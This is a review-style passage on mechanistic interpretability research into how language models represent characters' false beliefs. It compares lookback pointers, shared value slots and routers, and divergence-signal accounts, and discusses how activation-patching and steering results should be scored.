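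The second route is hard to take literally because of the word order. In the stories with two painters, the sentence about who saw whom comes after both colours. The state at "blue" is therefore the same whether or not Carol saw that coat of paint, and the model can't later add her belief there. The subspace at that word holds a colour that may or may not become part of her belief. The lookback would have to act later, by determining which colour the model retrieves when it answers.

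An asserted belief also needs some kind of retrieval to bring "blue" from the belief sentence to the end of the question. The router therefore looks much like the answer pointer that Prakash's team found at the final token of Llama-3-70B. Both select a word from the story without containing it, and both produce the right word when researchers move them into a run on a different text.

The two signals can't be quite the same, though. The pointer in the drinks stories picks out the first or second drink. In the cup texts, the belief sentence can come first or second, so a copied pointer to "the first colour" would retrieve the believed colour only about half the time, but the splice retrieved it every time. The router's signal must therefore distinguish the belief sentence from the reality sentence by something other than order. It might still work through a lookback, with a mark for "belief"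 as the pointer and a matching mark at the colour word as the address. The probe result shows that the colour word carries a suitable mark, but nobody has shown that the model uses it this way.

### Whether the router is specific to belief

In the cup text, Anna is the only person with a belief, and her belief is always false. A router that selects "what Anna believes" would therefore give the same answers as one that selects "what someone believes" or "the colour that isn't real". Selecting the colour that isn't real would resemble the bias toward the outdated location that Kouwenhoven's team found for the verb "thinks".

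Some evidence points to a signal broader than belief. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* trained subspaces on one kind of non-actual context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", and applied them unchanged to others, including beliefs, paintings and the past. Average transfer was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. All three exceeded the 0.70 that the researchers had set in advance as the mark of a shared mechanism, though two did so narrowly. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well. The researchers see no conflict with the separate routers for belief and reality, because the sharing is among contexts that a text marks as different from reality, all of which remain separate from the default.

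But the model must use more than a signal for "not real". The companion paper also used texts that distinguish what Alice used to believe from what she believes now. Past and present beliefs shared a value slot, with transfer of at least 0.90, but the router for each had no effect on answers about the other. The paper reports similar results for a painting of a photograph and for a painting inside a belief. It also reports a separate router for second-order belief in one model. The model can thus distinguish some non-actual contexts from each other at the question. The researchers leave open whether it also does so for simpler pairs, such as a belief and a painting, and the cup texts never require it to distinguish one person's belief from another's.

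## The view that belief questions are answered by general machinery for outdated information

The signal that selects Anna's belief may have little to do with minds if it can also select what a painting shows. Sahin and colleagues develop this idea, arguing that a model answers false-belief questions with machinery that registers whether a record still matches the world. The record can be a character's belief, a photograph, or a copied variable in a computer program. They call such a mismatch "divergence".

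### Photographs as a control for beliefs

The comparison with photographs comes from developmental psychology. In the false-photograph task, which Deborah Zaitchik published in 1990, someone photographs an object, which then moves. A child who can see only the back of the picture has to say where the object is in it. The task has the same structure as the Sally story, but nobody has to be mistaken. Three- and four-year-olds found it at least as hard as the belief task, which suggested that they struggle with outdated representations in general.

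Equal difficulty is weak evidence for a shared ability, though. In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues gave 66 children both tasks. The belief task was passed by 37 children and the photograph task by 33, but only 21 passed both. About 18 or 19 would be expected to pass both if the results were unrelated. In a follow-up with drawings, having children look at the back of the picture raised correct answers from 53% to 94%. Many children had probably been unsure whether the question was about the picture or the scene in front of them. Similarly, a model's scores on two tasks can't show whether it solves them in the same way.

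*Social cognitive impairment and autism* (Leekam, 2016) describes evidence that children with autism often fail belief tasks but excel at photograph tasks. *Taking common ground into account* reports that several regions of the human brain also respond more to false-belief stories than to false-photograph stories. Such findings made the photograph story a common control in the search for abilities specific to reasoning about minds.

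The control is flawed because a "false" photograph isn't false. Arora, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, illustrate this with an ice cream van. If Julia photographs the van at a pond and it then drives to the market place, her picture correctly shows an earlier moment. But if she thinks the van is at the lake when it is at the town hall, she is wrong about the present. A signpost that still points to the lake is wrong in the same way. According to Leekam, children with autism do poorly on questions about misleading signs as well as questions about beliefs. In brain scans, activity for signs resembles activity for photographs in one region on the right side, and activity for beliefs in the matching region on the left.

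Sahin's team compares beliefs with photographs and with copied lists in Python. Neither is wrong about the present, so the results concern outdated information. A story about a misleading signpost would match a false belief more closely.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

In one of the belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. Bob, its owner, then drives it to Juniper Lane, and Alice either watches him or is already out of sight. In the matching photograph story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after the move. There are two other sets of stories. One is about a change of hair colour, and the other is about a library book.

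The Python version is a short program:

```
a = ['D', 'R', '8', 'G', 'X', 'D']
b = a.copy()
a[1] = 'S'
```

The question is what b[1] is, which is the second entry of the list b because Python counts from zero. The command b = a.copy() makes a separate list, which keeps its "R" when the program changes a. If the second line is b = a instead, b is another name, or alias, for the same list, so its second entry becomes "S".

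| | Outdated record | Up-to-date record |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice misses the move: Elm Avenue | Alice watches the move: Juniper Lane |
| Photograph | taken before the move: Elm Avenue | taken after the move: Juniper Lane |
| Python | b = a.copy(): R | b = a: S |

The researchers use these materials to build pairs of stories that differ in divergence, in the correct answer, or in both. In every example below, the truck in the original story moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses the move, so the model answers "Elm Avenue".

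| What differs | Counterfactual story | Its correct answer | Answer the edit should favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | The truck moves from Juniper to Elm, and Alice watches | Elm | Juniper |
| Answer | The truck moves from Juniper to Elm, and Alice misses it | Juniper | Juniper |
| Both | The truck moves from Elm to Juniper, and Alice watches | Juniper | Juniper |

The first pair is the most informative because both stories have the answer "Elm", and copying the answer word from one to the other would change nothing. If an edit makes "Juniper" more likely, it must have carried over something like "Alice's information is current", which the model then applied to the original story. In the second pair, Alice's information is outdated in both stories, so an effect there points to components that carry the answer.

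### Scoring one head at a time

Sahin and colleagues edit a single attention head at a time. They take its output at the final token of the counterfactual story, put it in the same place in the original run, and compute a causal mediation score:

s = (f(p\*)[y_c] − f(p\*)[y_o]) − (f(p)[y_c] − f(p)[y_o])

Here p is the original prompt, and p\* is the same prompt run with the head edited. f(·)[y] is the logit of an answer y, y_o is the original correct answer, and y_c is the answer that the edit should favour. The score is the same change in logit difference as in the first section, but for one head.

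For the first pair in the table, y_o is "Elm" and y_c is "Juniper", so a positive score means the head moved the model toward "Juniper". Averaging each head's scores over all the pairs of one type gives a profile with one score for each of the 1,920 heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The strongest head averaged about 5.4 on belief pairs like the first one.

### Two groups of heads

In Qwen, when only divergence changes in the belief stories, the heads with large effects are mostly in layers 29 to 35, and when only the answer changes, they are in layers 36 to 46. The correlation between the two profiles is only 0.21. The order of the layers is the same in Gemma-2-27B-it, a larger model from a different company. Both models therefore seem to register whether Alice's information is current before they retrieve a location.

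When both properties change, each head's score is close to the sum of its scores when each property changes alone. Across all heads, this sum correlates with the double-change profile at 0.98 in Qwen and 0.986 in Gemma. In Qwen, the divergence profile alone reaches 0.81 and the answer profile alone 0.72. Shuffling the heads within each layer lowers the correlation to 0.45 or less, so the match depends on individual heads and not just on which layers are active.

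These sums show that a head's effect through one property hardly depends on whether the other also changes. Because they come from separate edits to single heads, they don't show what would happen if the researchers replaced both groups at once.

The same heads also matter in tasks without beliefs. The divergence profiles correlate at 0.76 for beliefs and photographs, 0.85 for photographs and Python code, and 0.87 for beliefs and Python code. The belief profile is therefore closer to the Python profile than to the photograph profile, even though the photograph stories share the belief stories' streets, trucks and question format. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an earlier version of the study, gave the same account based on beliefs and photographs alone, so the Python task tested that account on very different material.

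The answer heads are general too. Their belief profile correlates at 0.96 with their profile for photographs and at 0.71 with their profile for code. It also correlates at 0.91 with their profile for a control story that only gives the location of something, with no observer or photograph. These heads probably fetch words from a text for many purposes.

### Steering belief answers with photographs and code

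Two tasks can use the same heads for different signals. A head might write one direction when Alice's belief is outdated and an unrelated direction when a photograph is outdated. To test this, Sahin's team took directions from one task and used them to steer the model on another.

They chose 22 heads in layers 28 to 36 with large divergence scores on belief stories, leaving out the strongest answer heads. For each head and task, they subtracted its mean output on outdated records from its mean output on up-to-date ones. They then edited the head's output z:

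z_new = z + α s ‖d_target‖ · d_source / ‖d_source‖

The formula rescales d_source, a direction taken from one task, to the length of d_target, the corresponding difference in the task the model is answering. The sign s is +1 if the record in the prompt is outdated and −1 if it is up to date, so with α = 1 the edit always pushes toward the opposite status. All the directions have the same length on a given task, so any difference in their effects must come from where they point.

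For belief prompts, the researchers report how far the edit moved the logit difference toward the wrong answer, minus the effect of a random direction. For the other two tasks, the table shows the edit's effect as a share of the effect of the task's own direction.

| Source of the direction | Belief prompts | Photograph prompts | Python prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | +20.9 logits | 68% | 36% |
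| Photographs | +23.2 logits | 100% | 39% |
| Python | +15.6 logits | 23% | 100% |

The first column is the best evidence for the general account. A direction from stories about photographs moves belief answers more than the direction from belief stories does, even though the researchers computed the belief direction on the same prompts they tested. A direction from Python lists has three quarters of the belief direction's effect. Reversing the sign of any of these directions moves the answer the other way. When the researchers gave each of the 22 heads another head's direction, the effect fell to within one logit of zero, so disturbing these heads alone doesn't explain the result.

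The directions transfer less well to the other tasks. Directions from stories have less than 40% of the full effect on code, and the direction from code has less than a quarter of the full effect on photographs. The tasks therefore share part of a signal in these heads, but part also seems to be specific to each task.

Unlike the constant push that Zhu's and Bortoletto's teams used, this steering has a sign that depends on whether the record in the prompt is outdated. The researchers supply that information themselves, so the experiment can show that the heads' output along these directions controls which of two values the model gives, but not how the model determines that Alice missed the move.

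### Redirecting attention between the old and the current location

The account requires the divergence signal to affect which location the answer heads fetch. Sahin and colleagues looked for this link in 26 answer heads in layers 42 to 46 of Qwen. They computed the mean residual-stream state after layer 41 on false-belief prompts, subtracted the mean on true-belief prompts, and multiplied the difference by 4. They then subtracted the result from the final-token state on new false-belief prompts and added it on true-belief prompts.

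Before the edit, these heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one when Alice's belief was false. When her belief was true, they gave 6.8% to the old location and 12.0% to the current one. After subtraction, the heads attended more to the current location than to the old one on false-belief prompts, and after addition they attended more to the old location than to the current one on true-belief prompts.

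The answers changed less often. The model switched to the other location on 31% of true-belief prompts and 5% of false-belief prompts. One likely reason is that the edit comes after answer heads in layers 36 to 41 have added information about the original answer.

Even when the answer stayed the same, the logits shifted by an average of 13.5 for false beliefs and 5.4 for true ones. To find out how much of this shift came from redirected attention, the researchers changed the heads' query vectors, which determine where a head attends.

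| Test | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the edit, but restore the 26 heads' original queries | undoes 21% of the shift | undoes 58% |
| Keep the edit, but restore the queries of 26 other heads in the same layers | undoes 5% | undoes 7% |
| Put only the changed queries into an unedited run | reproduces 30% | reproduces 33% |

Redirected attention is therefore one cause of the shift, but for false beliefs, most of the effect must reach the answer in other ways, perhaps through other heads or more directly through the residual stream. Sahin's team suggests that the divergence signal selects between the outdated and the current value, and that a lookback like those Prakash's team describes then finds the right token.

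### Outdated or just mentioned first

In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated location is always mentioned first. A signal that meant "the first location" would therefore give the same answers as one that meant "the outdated location", and would transfer between the two tasks just as well. Programs are easier to vary, so the team used them to examine what the divergence heads represent.

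They ran Qwen on 144 programs and compared the heads' outputs for every pair of programs, a method called representational similarity analysis. The distance between two outputs is one minus their cosine similarity, so it is small when the outputs point in nearly the same direction. They then checked how well the distances matched an idealized pattern in which two programs are alike if both ask about a copy or both ask about an alias, and different otherwise. They scored the match by rank order, with 1 being a perfect match.

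The divergence heads chosen on code scored 0.85, and those chosen only on belief stories scored 0.78. Patterns based on where the queried entry stood in the program scored at most 0.30. The answer heads chosen on code best matched a different pattern, in which programs with the same answer are alike, and scored 0.46 on it.

The score of 0.85 may partly reflect wording, since only some of the programs contain the command to copy. In a second set, every program made both a copy and an alias of the same list, using varied copying commands, and the question could be about either one. The score for copy against alias fell to 0.29 for the heads chosen on code and 0.23 for those chosen on beliefs. Scores for the position of the queried entry were higher, at 0.41 and 0.50. These measurements were noisier, with an estimated maximum score of about 0.5 to 0.6, but they suggest that the heads carry a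 good deal of information about position as well as divergence.

In the second set, some questions were about an entry that the program never changed, so the copy and the original list still agreed on it. The heads' outputs depended on whether the question was about the copied list, and it made almost no further difference whether the entry had changed. The signal therefore seems to apply to the whole record rather than to single entries. If it works the same way for beliefs, it would mark Sally's information as outdated even when the question is about an object that nobody moved.

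In another check, the researchers padded pairs of programs with comments so that the token with the right answer was at the same position in both. Copying the heads' outputs from one program to the other still had 89% to 99% of its usual effect, so the effect doesn't depend on that position.

None of these checks fully separates divergence from order of mention. A program has to create a list before it can change an entry, so the old value always comes before the new one. A story could avoid this by giving the current location first: "The truck is on Juniper Lane. Bob drove it there from Elm Avenue while Alice was away." The steering should still work on such stories if the divergence heads encode which location is outdated, but it should push toward the wrong location if they encode which was mentioned first.

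### Hypotheticals, paintings and the past

Steele and colleagues avoid this confound in their texts about cups by varying whether the belief sentence comes first or second. Their companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, also compares belief with more contexts, including paintings, dreams, the past and hypotheticals.

Linguists disagree about whether these expressions belong together. Formal semanticists, who study meaning using logic, separate them because they permit different inferences. For example, if Anna believes that the tour guide is late, and the tour guide is the driver, it doesn't follow that she believes the driver is late. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead proposed that all such expressions open a "mental space" in which an object can have different properties from those it has in reality.

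The transfer between contexts described in the previous section favours Fauconnier's view. It averaged 0.71 to 0.89 across three models. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace trained on one kind of context changed the answer in 100% of cases on that kind and 81% to 85% on other kinds. Random subspaces of the same size changed 28% to 38% of answers.

The subspaces had eight dimensions, but four worked almost as well. The subspaces also worked on a kind of context that the researchers added later. A subspace trained on the past changed answers about the future in 81% to 90% of cases, compared with 27% to 33% for a random subspace.

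Belief does not form a separate category in these results. In all three models, transfer between belief and hypothetical or merely possible contexts was slightly higher than is typical between different kinds of context. Probes found one cluster of dreams, films and paintings and another of the two contexts about the past, but they separated belief from hypotheticals no more than from other contexts.

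This supports the claim that models handle beliefs with more general machinery, but it implies a different category from Sahin's. If a single signal covers all these cases, it can't just mean "outdated", because a hypothetical green cup was never green, or "unreal", because a copied Python list is as real as the original. It would have to mean something broader, such as "use a value other than the current, actual one". The two teams may also have found different signals. They studied different models from the Qwen family, and neither tested its directions on the other's materials.

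### The search for something specific to belief

Sahin and colleagues didn't find a circuit specific to belief, and they say this doesn't show none exists. Their main steering experiment starts with heads that matter for belief and tests whether those heads also work in other tasks. This is a good way to find shared machinery, but it can miss components that the model uses only for belief questions.

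The counts of significant heads allow for the possibility that some components are specific to belief. In Qwen, 49 heads had a significant effect when divergence changed in belief stories, compared with 19 in photograph stories, so at least 30 were significant only for belief. However, the threshold for significance was higher for photographs. In Gemma, more heads were significant for photographs (47) than for beliefs (38).

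Other researchers have used a method from neuroscience to search directly for belief-specific components. They look for units (single numbers in a layer's output) that respond differently to belief stories than to control stories, set those units to zero, and test whether the model gets worse at theory-of-mind questions.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried this on 11 language models with 10 false-belief and 10 false-photograph stories. Silencing the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the contrast between the two did no more significant damage on three belief tests than silencing random units. Units selected for responding more strongly to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic mattered more for the belief tests than the supposed belief units.

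*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used far more material, with 100 new stories of each type, and had more success. Its control stories include outdated records other than photographs, such as an old bus schedule. Across 20 models, silencing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind accuracy, and by slightly more than silencing units that didn't distinguish the stories. Silencing the selected units had no clear effect on general language tests. But in the models checked, it caused a similar drop in entity tracking, which requires following objects as a text describes changes to them. The units that respond differently to beliefs may therefore also support tracking situations more generally.

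Both experiments are imprecise. Each unit usually takes part in many computations, so the damage to theory-of-mind scores is weak evidence that the selected units represent beliefs. A signal like the one Sahin's team steers can also be spread over many units, and silencing 1% of them could easily leave it intact, so the failure to find belief units is weak evidence that none exist.

Stories in which two characters know different things may be a better test. Each of Sahin's belief questions concerns one character and one change. If Alice missed the truck's move and Carol watched it, a signal that someone's information is outdated would not be enough, because the model would also have to connect that signal to the right person. The programs with both a copy and an alias pose a similar problem, and in those programs the heads' outputs did reflect, at least weakly, which list the question was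 about. Sahin's team leaves the two-character version to future work.

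## Whether belief and reality are stored separately

The four accounts come from experiments on different stories, so their results rarely contradict each other directly. Working out what each account predicts for the same pair of stories shows where they disagree. The invented pair below has more places than the earlier marble stories, so that different signals lead to different answers.

### One pair of stories, four predictions

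In the original story, Sally puts a marble in the basket and leaves. Ben watches Anne move it to the box, then leaves too. Anne then moves it to the drawer. Sally still thinks the marble is in the basket and Ben thinks it is in the box, but it is in the drawer.

In the counterfactual story, Sally puts a marble in the jar, then stays and watches Anne move the marble to the tin, which stands next to an empty sack.

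Both stories end with "Sally thinks the marble is in the". Without edits, the answer is "basket" in the original story and "tin" in the counterfactual one. The vector at the final token of the counterfactual run could identify the tin in four ways, each of which would lead to a different answer when the vector is copied into the original run: "tin" if it identifies the tin by name, "box" if as the second place mentioned, "basket" if as the place where Sally believes the marble is, and "drawer" if as the marble's current place.

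The table also includes an edit at a value token, the word for a place in the story. Researchers would find the directions that control answers about what Sally thinks, then use those directions to replace "drawer" with "tin" and ask the model where the marble really is.

| Account | Value token (question about reality) | Final token, middle layers (question about Sally) | Final token, late layers (question about Sally) |
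|---|---|---|---|
| Separate belief directions | drawer | tin | tin |
| Pointers into the story | tin | box | tin |
| Shared slot and router | tin | basket | tin |
| Divergence | tin | drawer | tin |

The late layers don't divide the accounts, since on all of them the final token ends up holding the answer word.

The accounts make conflicting predictions about the value token. If Sally's beliefs had separate directions, those directions should have no effect on an answer about reality. The pointer and slot accounts predict "tin", because on both of them the place has the same format whoever believes in it. The divergence account is mainly about selection, but its answer heads work much the same way for beliefs and for plain statements of location, which also suggests "tin". The cup experiments of Steele and colleagues support "tin" too, because directions found on belief questions worked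 almost as well on reality questions. That counts against separate directions for the content of a belief. It doesn't undermine the steering results in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), by Zhu's team, because adding a constant vector could change which of two places the model chooses without affecting how it stores them.

The four accounts each make a different prediction for the middle layers, but they conflict only if each is meant to be complete. A whole vector can hold several signals at once. If it holds both "second place" and "current place", the model's answer depends on which one the later layers use.

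The existing experiments can't settle whether belief and reality are stored separately, because each set of stories rules out only some of the possible signals. In the drinks stories, nobody refills a container, so no drink is outdated. In the cup texts, the sentence order varies, so a pointer based on order would fail, but Anna's belief is always false. In the food truck stories, the outdated street always comes first.

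Prakash and colleagues ran a transplant on BigToM that illustrates the overlap. The right answer was "almond milk" in the original story and "thrilling plot" in an unrelated counterfactual story. Copying the final token's vector at layers 33 to 51 of Llama-3-70B made the model answer "oat milk", while copying it after layer 59 produced "thrilling plot". The team attributes "oat milk" to a pointer to the first state. But in a story like Noor's, the first state is also the outdated one, so a divergence signal would also produce "oat milk".

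The choice of models is less of an obstacle, because Prakash's and Sahin's teams both studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Steele's team studied its base version. One model could therefore be tested on the whole table.

### A mark that a probe can read and a swap leaves alone

The sharpest apparent contradiction is between two results in one paper. Steele and colleagues trained a linear probe on the vectors at colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict whether each word came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of word, was 1.000 in layers 1 to 28, and near chance with shuffled labels. Yet in the same model, the value slot found on one kind of question had 92% of its full effect on the other. The slot therefore seems not to depend on which sentence the colour word came from, even though the probe could identify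 the sentence from the vector at that same word.

A hypothetical vector with two numbers shows how both can be true. The first number stands for the colour (1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green) and the second for the source (+1 for belief, −1 for reality). In the text about Anna's cup, the vector would be (1, +1) at "blue" and (2, −1) at "red". A probe that reads the second number would always distinguish belief from reality correctly.

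The slot swap replaces the first number, the slot, and leaves the second, the mark, unchanged, so it works equally well in the belief and reality sentences. Putting green into the belief sentence gives (3, +1), and the model answers that Anna thinks the cup is green. Putting it into the reality sentence gives (3, −1), and the model answers that the cup really is green. In the formula for subspace swaps, W replaces the part containing the slot, and I − W preserves the part containing the mark.

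The team's basic swap would also fail to detect the mark if the slot did contain it. The new colour comes from a text of the same form, so a colour from one belief sentence replaces a colour from another. Both colours carry a mark of +1, so the swap leaves the mark unchanged. Finding a neutral slot therefore shows that believed and true colours share a format, but it can't show that the model ignores the mark.

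The probe with the perfect score may also be detecting little more than a trace of the preceding words. One colour follows "Anna believes the cup is" and the other follows "In reality the cup is", and the probe already succeeds after one layer. The model does need some such trace, because the sentences come in random order and it couldn't select the right colour without one.

A more direct test would swap the marks but leave the colours in place, giving the vectors (1, −1) and (2, +1). If the model uses the marks to find colours, its answers should be that Anna thinks the cup is red and that the cup is really blue. If the answers stayed the same, the model might not be using the marks, or it might have another way to find the colours. Prakash's team did something similar when it swapped the addresses at the two drinks, but Steele's team has not reported such an edit.

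The model keeps the two colours at different words but in the same format, and the difference between them is readable. Whether that counts as separate storage depends on which of these properties "separate" refers to.

The cup texts state both values, but in ordinary use a model has often learned the facts in training. *Mechanist* (2026) gives the example of a model reading that James believes the final is in Los Angeles, when the model has learned that it is in New Jersey. The model may then wrongly give Los Angeles as the real location, or New Jersey as James's belief. In Pythia-1B, the study identifies a head in layer 4 that writes attributed beliefs and three heads, in layers 7, 9 and 12, that correct what the study calls personal beliefs. This is evidence of separate components, but it doesn't contradict the shared slot, because a text that never mentions New Jersey has no second value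 token that could share a format with "Los Angeles".

### What Anna thinks Ben thinks

Second-order beliefs (beliefs about beliefs) test whether two categories are enough. In one text that Steele and colleagues used, Ben believes a red cup is blue, and Anna knows its true colour. The model is asked what colour Anna thinks Ben believes the cup is, and the correct answer is "blue".

Base models with up to 32 billion parameters failed, usually giving the true colour. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% before instruction training and 94% after it. Part of this gap comes from the prompt. When the prompt led them through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, the base versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 99% and 100%. Success can also depend on the kind of story. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on one kind but 57% to 65% on stories about a moved object, where it mostly answered by position.

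Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses the same value slot for the nested question as for the simple one. The subspace found on first-order beliefs had 90% of its full effect on second-order beliefs, and the subspace found on second-order beliefs had its full effect on first-order ones. This is expected, because the word "blue" comes before the question, in an ordinary sentence about Ben's belief, so the two questions could differ only in how later layers use its vector.

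The router result is more informative. The test needs a text with three colours, so that what Anna thinks Ben believes differs from what he really believes. Steele's team used stories about deception for this. In base Qwen2.5-14B, the first-order and nested questions had separate routers, and neither router affected answers to the other question. The colour from the anchor text never appeared.

Each half of this finding comes from a single model, and the two models differ. Steele and colleagues report both halves in an appendix as preliminary and describe the second-order result as their least replicated. The companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gives the general pattern broader support, though from a case that involves only one mind, a painting inside a belief. In that case, it found a reused slot (transfer of 0.97) and a separate router, and the pattern held in three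 model families.

If the router result holds up, a signal that only separates outdated from current information can't be the whole mechanism. Ben's belief and Anna's idea of it both differ from reality, so such a signal would not distinguish between them.

### How the accounts might fit together

Sahin and colleagues suggest that divergence and lookbacks are parts of one process, in which the divergence signal selects either the stored or the current value and a lookback fetches it. For Sally in the three-place story, the signal would be "stored" and the lookback would fetch "basket".

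This would also explain why the two teams describe the pointer differently. Sahin's team says it represents a role, such as "the value before the change", while Prakash's team says it represents a position, such as "second". In the drinks stories, nothing changes after the characters fill the containers, so there are no old and new values to choose between, only positions.

Steele and colleagues suggest that their router may be close to the pointer side of a lookback. They do not equate the two, because they edited the residual stream at the question rather than the queries and keys through which a pointer would have to work. Their companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, states that the belief paper showed this link, although the belief paper itself leaves it open.

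If both proposals are right, the predictions for the middle layers could describe successive stages. Copying the final token's vector at progressively later layers might at first leave the answer as "basket", while the vector holds only the instruction to report Sally's belief. The answer might then change to "drawer" once the vector marks her information as current, to "box" once the model has turned this into a position, and finally to "tin". A model could also skip or combine some of these stages.

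The layers found so far don't establish such an order, because their ranges overlap and come from different models. The divergence heads lie about 60% to 73% of the way through Qwen2.5-14B, and the ordering pointer is active from about 43% to 65% of the way through Llama-3-70B.

### The missing tests

Lookbacks depend on a match between a query and a key, so the most direct test is to edit both. Sahin's team has edited queries, and those edits accounted for part of the effect of its steering. None of the teams has reported editing the keys at the story's words. Swapping the keys at "basket" and "box", without changing the words' other information, should make a head that would have retrieved "basket" retrieve "box" instead. Swapping the matching parts of the query as well should restore "basket".

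The same method could show whether the router is a pointer. Researchers would splice in the belief router, which normally changes the answer from "red" to "blue", and then restore the original queries of the heads that read the colour words. If the answer went back to "red", the router would have to work by directing those heads.

Stories also need at least three candidate places. Prakash's team has already used three drinks, but nobody in those stories had a false belief.

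For the question of belief, the most important requirement is that two characters hold different false beliefs, as Sally and Ben do in the three-place story. Suppose researchers copy the final token's vector into this story from a question about Ben in another story, where his outdated place is the first one mentioned. The model should answer "basket" if the vector carries an ordering pointer, and "box" if it carries a signal that refers to Ben. A signal that means only "outdated" would fit both places. Sahin and colleagues call this kind of comparison an important target for future work.

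Such stories may be too hard for Prakash's three models, which struggled when a text had both three characters and visibility sentences. The newer open models that You's team used may be better candidates.

### What would count as representing a belief

A complete map of these signals would not settle whether any of them counts as a belief representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria, which Prakash and colleagues misattribute to Bortoletto's team.

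- **Accuracy:** What researchers decode from the representation should mostly be true, on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** The decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent, survive rephrasing, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- **Uniformity:** The same representation, decoded in the same way, should work across subjects.
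- **Use:** The model's output should depend on the representation.

All four are matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. In one case, probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts fell to 40–60% when the researchers added sentences with "not". A representation of what most Westerners believe could pass a test of coherence alone, since those opinions can also be consistent.

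The criteria concern a model's own beliefs about the world, so they need adapting for Sally's beliefs. An accurate representation of her belief must match what she should think given what she saw, even though this is false in the most important cases.

Transplants are best at testing whether a model uses a representation, and all four accounts have some evidence that it does. The evidence on uniformity, or whether the representation is the same across different kinds of content, is mixed. The value slot works for materials as well as colours, but Prakash's team found that the pointer occupies quite different subspaces in the drinks stories and in BigToM.

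Little work has tested whether the beliefs that models represent are coherent. If Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, the same representation should imply that she thinks it is not in the box. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* gives some reason to doubt that it would, although its sorting task wasn't about beliefs. An edit in Qwen2.5-3B changed the reported colour without changing who received the object. If belief works the same way, the subspace that controls the reported value is only part of what a belief would require.

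The value slot also fails a more basic requirement, because it can hold "blue" without indicating who believes it, or whether anyone does. The better candidate is the whole arrangement that links Anna, the cup and "blue" and lets the model select that colour when asked about Anna. Steele's team takes no position on whether its findings meet the four criteria.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applies these criteria to models' own beliefs, using probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and the directions were consistent across subjects when the training data were diverse. A similar study of characters' beliefs would also have to check that the representation of Sally's belief is not also the representation of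 Ben's.

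## How reliably an edit changes the answer

Several of the edits described so far have perfect or nearly perfect scores, but these scores measure different things. The same score can indicate strong control in one experiment and almost none in another.

### What the scores count

| Experiment | What the score measures | Score of an edit with no specific effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues, drinks | share of edited runs that give the predicted word | 0 if the answer stays the same |
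| Steele and colleagues, transfer | effect on one kind of question, as a share of the subspace's effect on its own kind | 0 |
| *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, paintings | share of edited runs that give the colour in the painting | about 0.58 |
| Sahin and colleagues, steering of heads | shift in logit difference beyond that of a random direction | 0 logits, with no upper limit |
| Chulo and Joshi, steering | share of belief questions answered correctly | 0.325, the unedited accuracy |

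A score of 0.60 would be a clear success in the first row and barely distinguishable from nothing in the third.

Answer format affects both a model's accuracy and the measured effect of an intervention. You et al. asked the same questions with and without a list of seven options. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34% without the options and 92% with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from 36% to 30%. Hiding the paragraph that determines a character's belief lowered the log-probability of Gemma 4 31B's correct answers by 16.9 nats without options but by only 9.0 with them, probably because the model could also rule out wrong options. Results from studies that score option letters, such as those on BigToM, are therefore hard to compare with results from studies that score the next word.

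The effect of keeping only stories that the unedited model answers correctly depends on how hard the stories are. For Llama-3-70B on the drinks stories, this removes less than a tenth of the items, but for nested beliefs it could change what the experiment tests. Some of You's nested questions have the same answer as a simpler question, such as where the object really is. Gemma got 64% of these right, but only 10% of those without such a shortcut. If the two kinds were equally common, about 86% of its correct answers would be to questions with a shortcut. An edit could then work on every story the model answered correctly and still reveal little about how it handles nested beliefs.

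### A shift of 13 logits with the same answer

Sahin and colleagues provide the clearest case of a large effect that changes few answers. They edited the residual stream after layer 41, subtracting the difference between false and true beliefs on false-belief prompts and adding it on true-belief prompts.

| | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift toward the other location | 13.5 logits | 5.4 logits |
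| Accuracy before the edit | 96.9% | 92.9% |
| Accuracy after the edit | 94.2% | 64.4% |

The larger shift changed accuracy much less because the answer changes only when the shift exceeds the right answer's lead. Suppose that when Alice misses the truck's move, "Elm" leads "Juniper" by 18 logits. A shift of 13.5 leaves a lead of 4.5, so "Elm" is still about 90 times as probable. If Alice watches the move and "Juniper" leads by only 4, a shift of 5.4 puts "Elm" ahead by 1.4. The leads of 18 and 4 are invented, but the accuracies imply that the real lead was larger than the shift on most false-belief prompts.

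Readers need both the accuracy and the logits to judge an edit, and ideally the size of the lead before the edit. The false-belief edit would look more than twice as strong as the true-belief edit if judged only by logits, but it would look like a failure if judged only by accuracy, since a random direction of the same length left accuracy at 94.7%.

### Hand-built and learned edits

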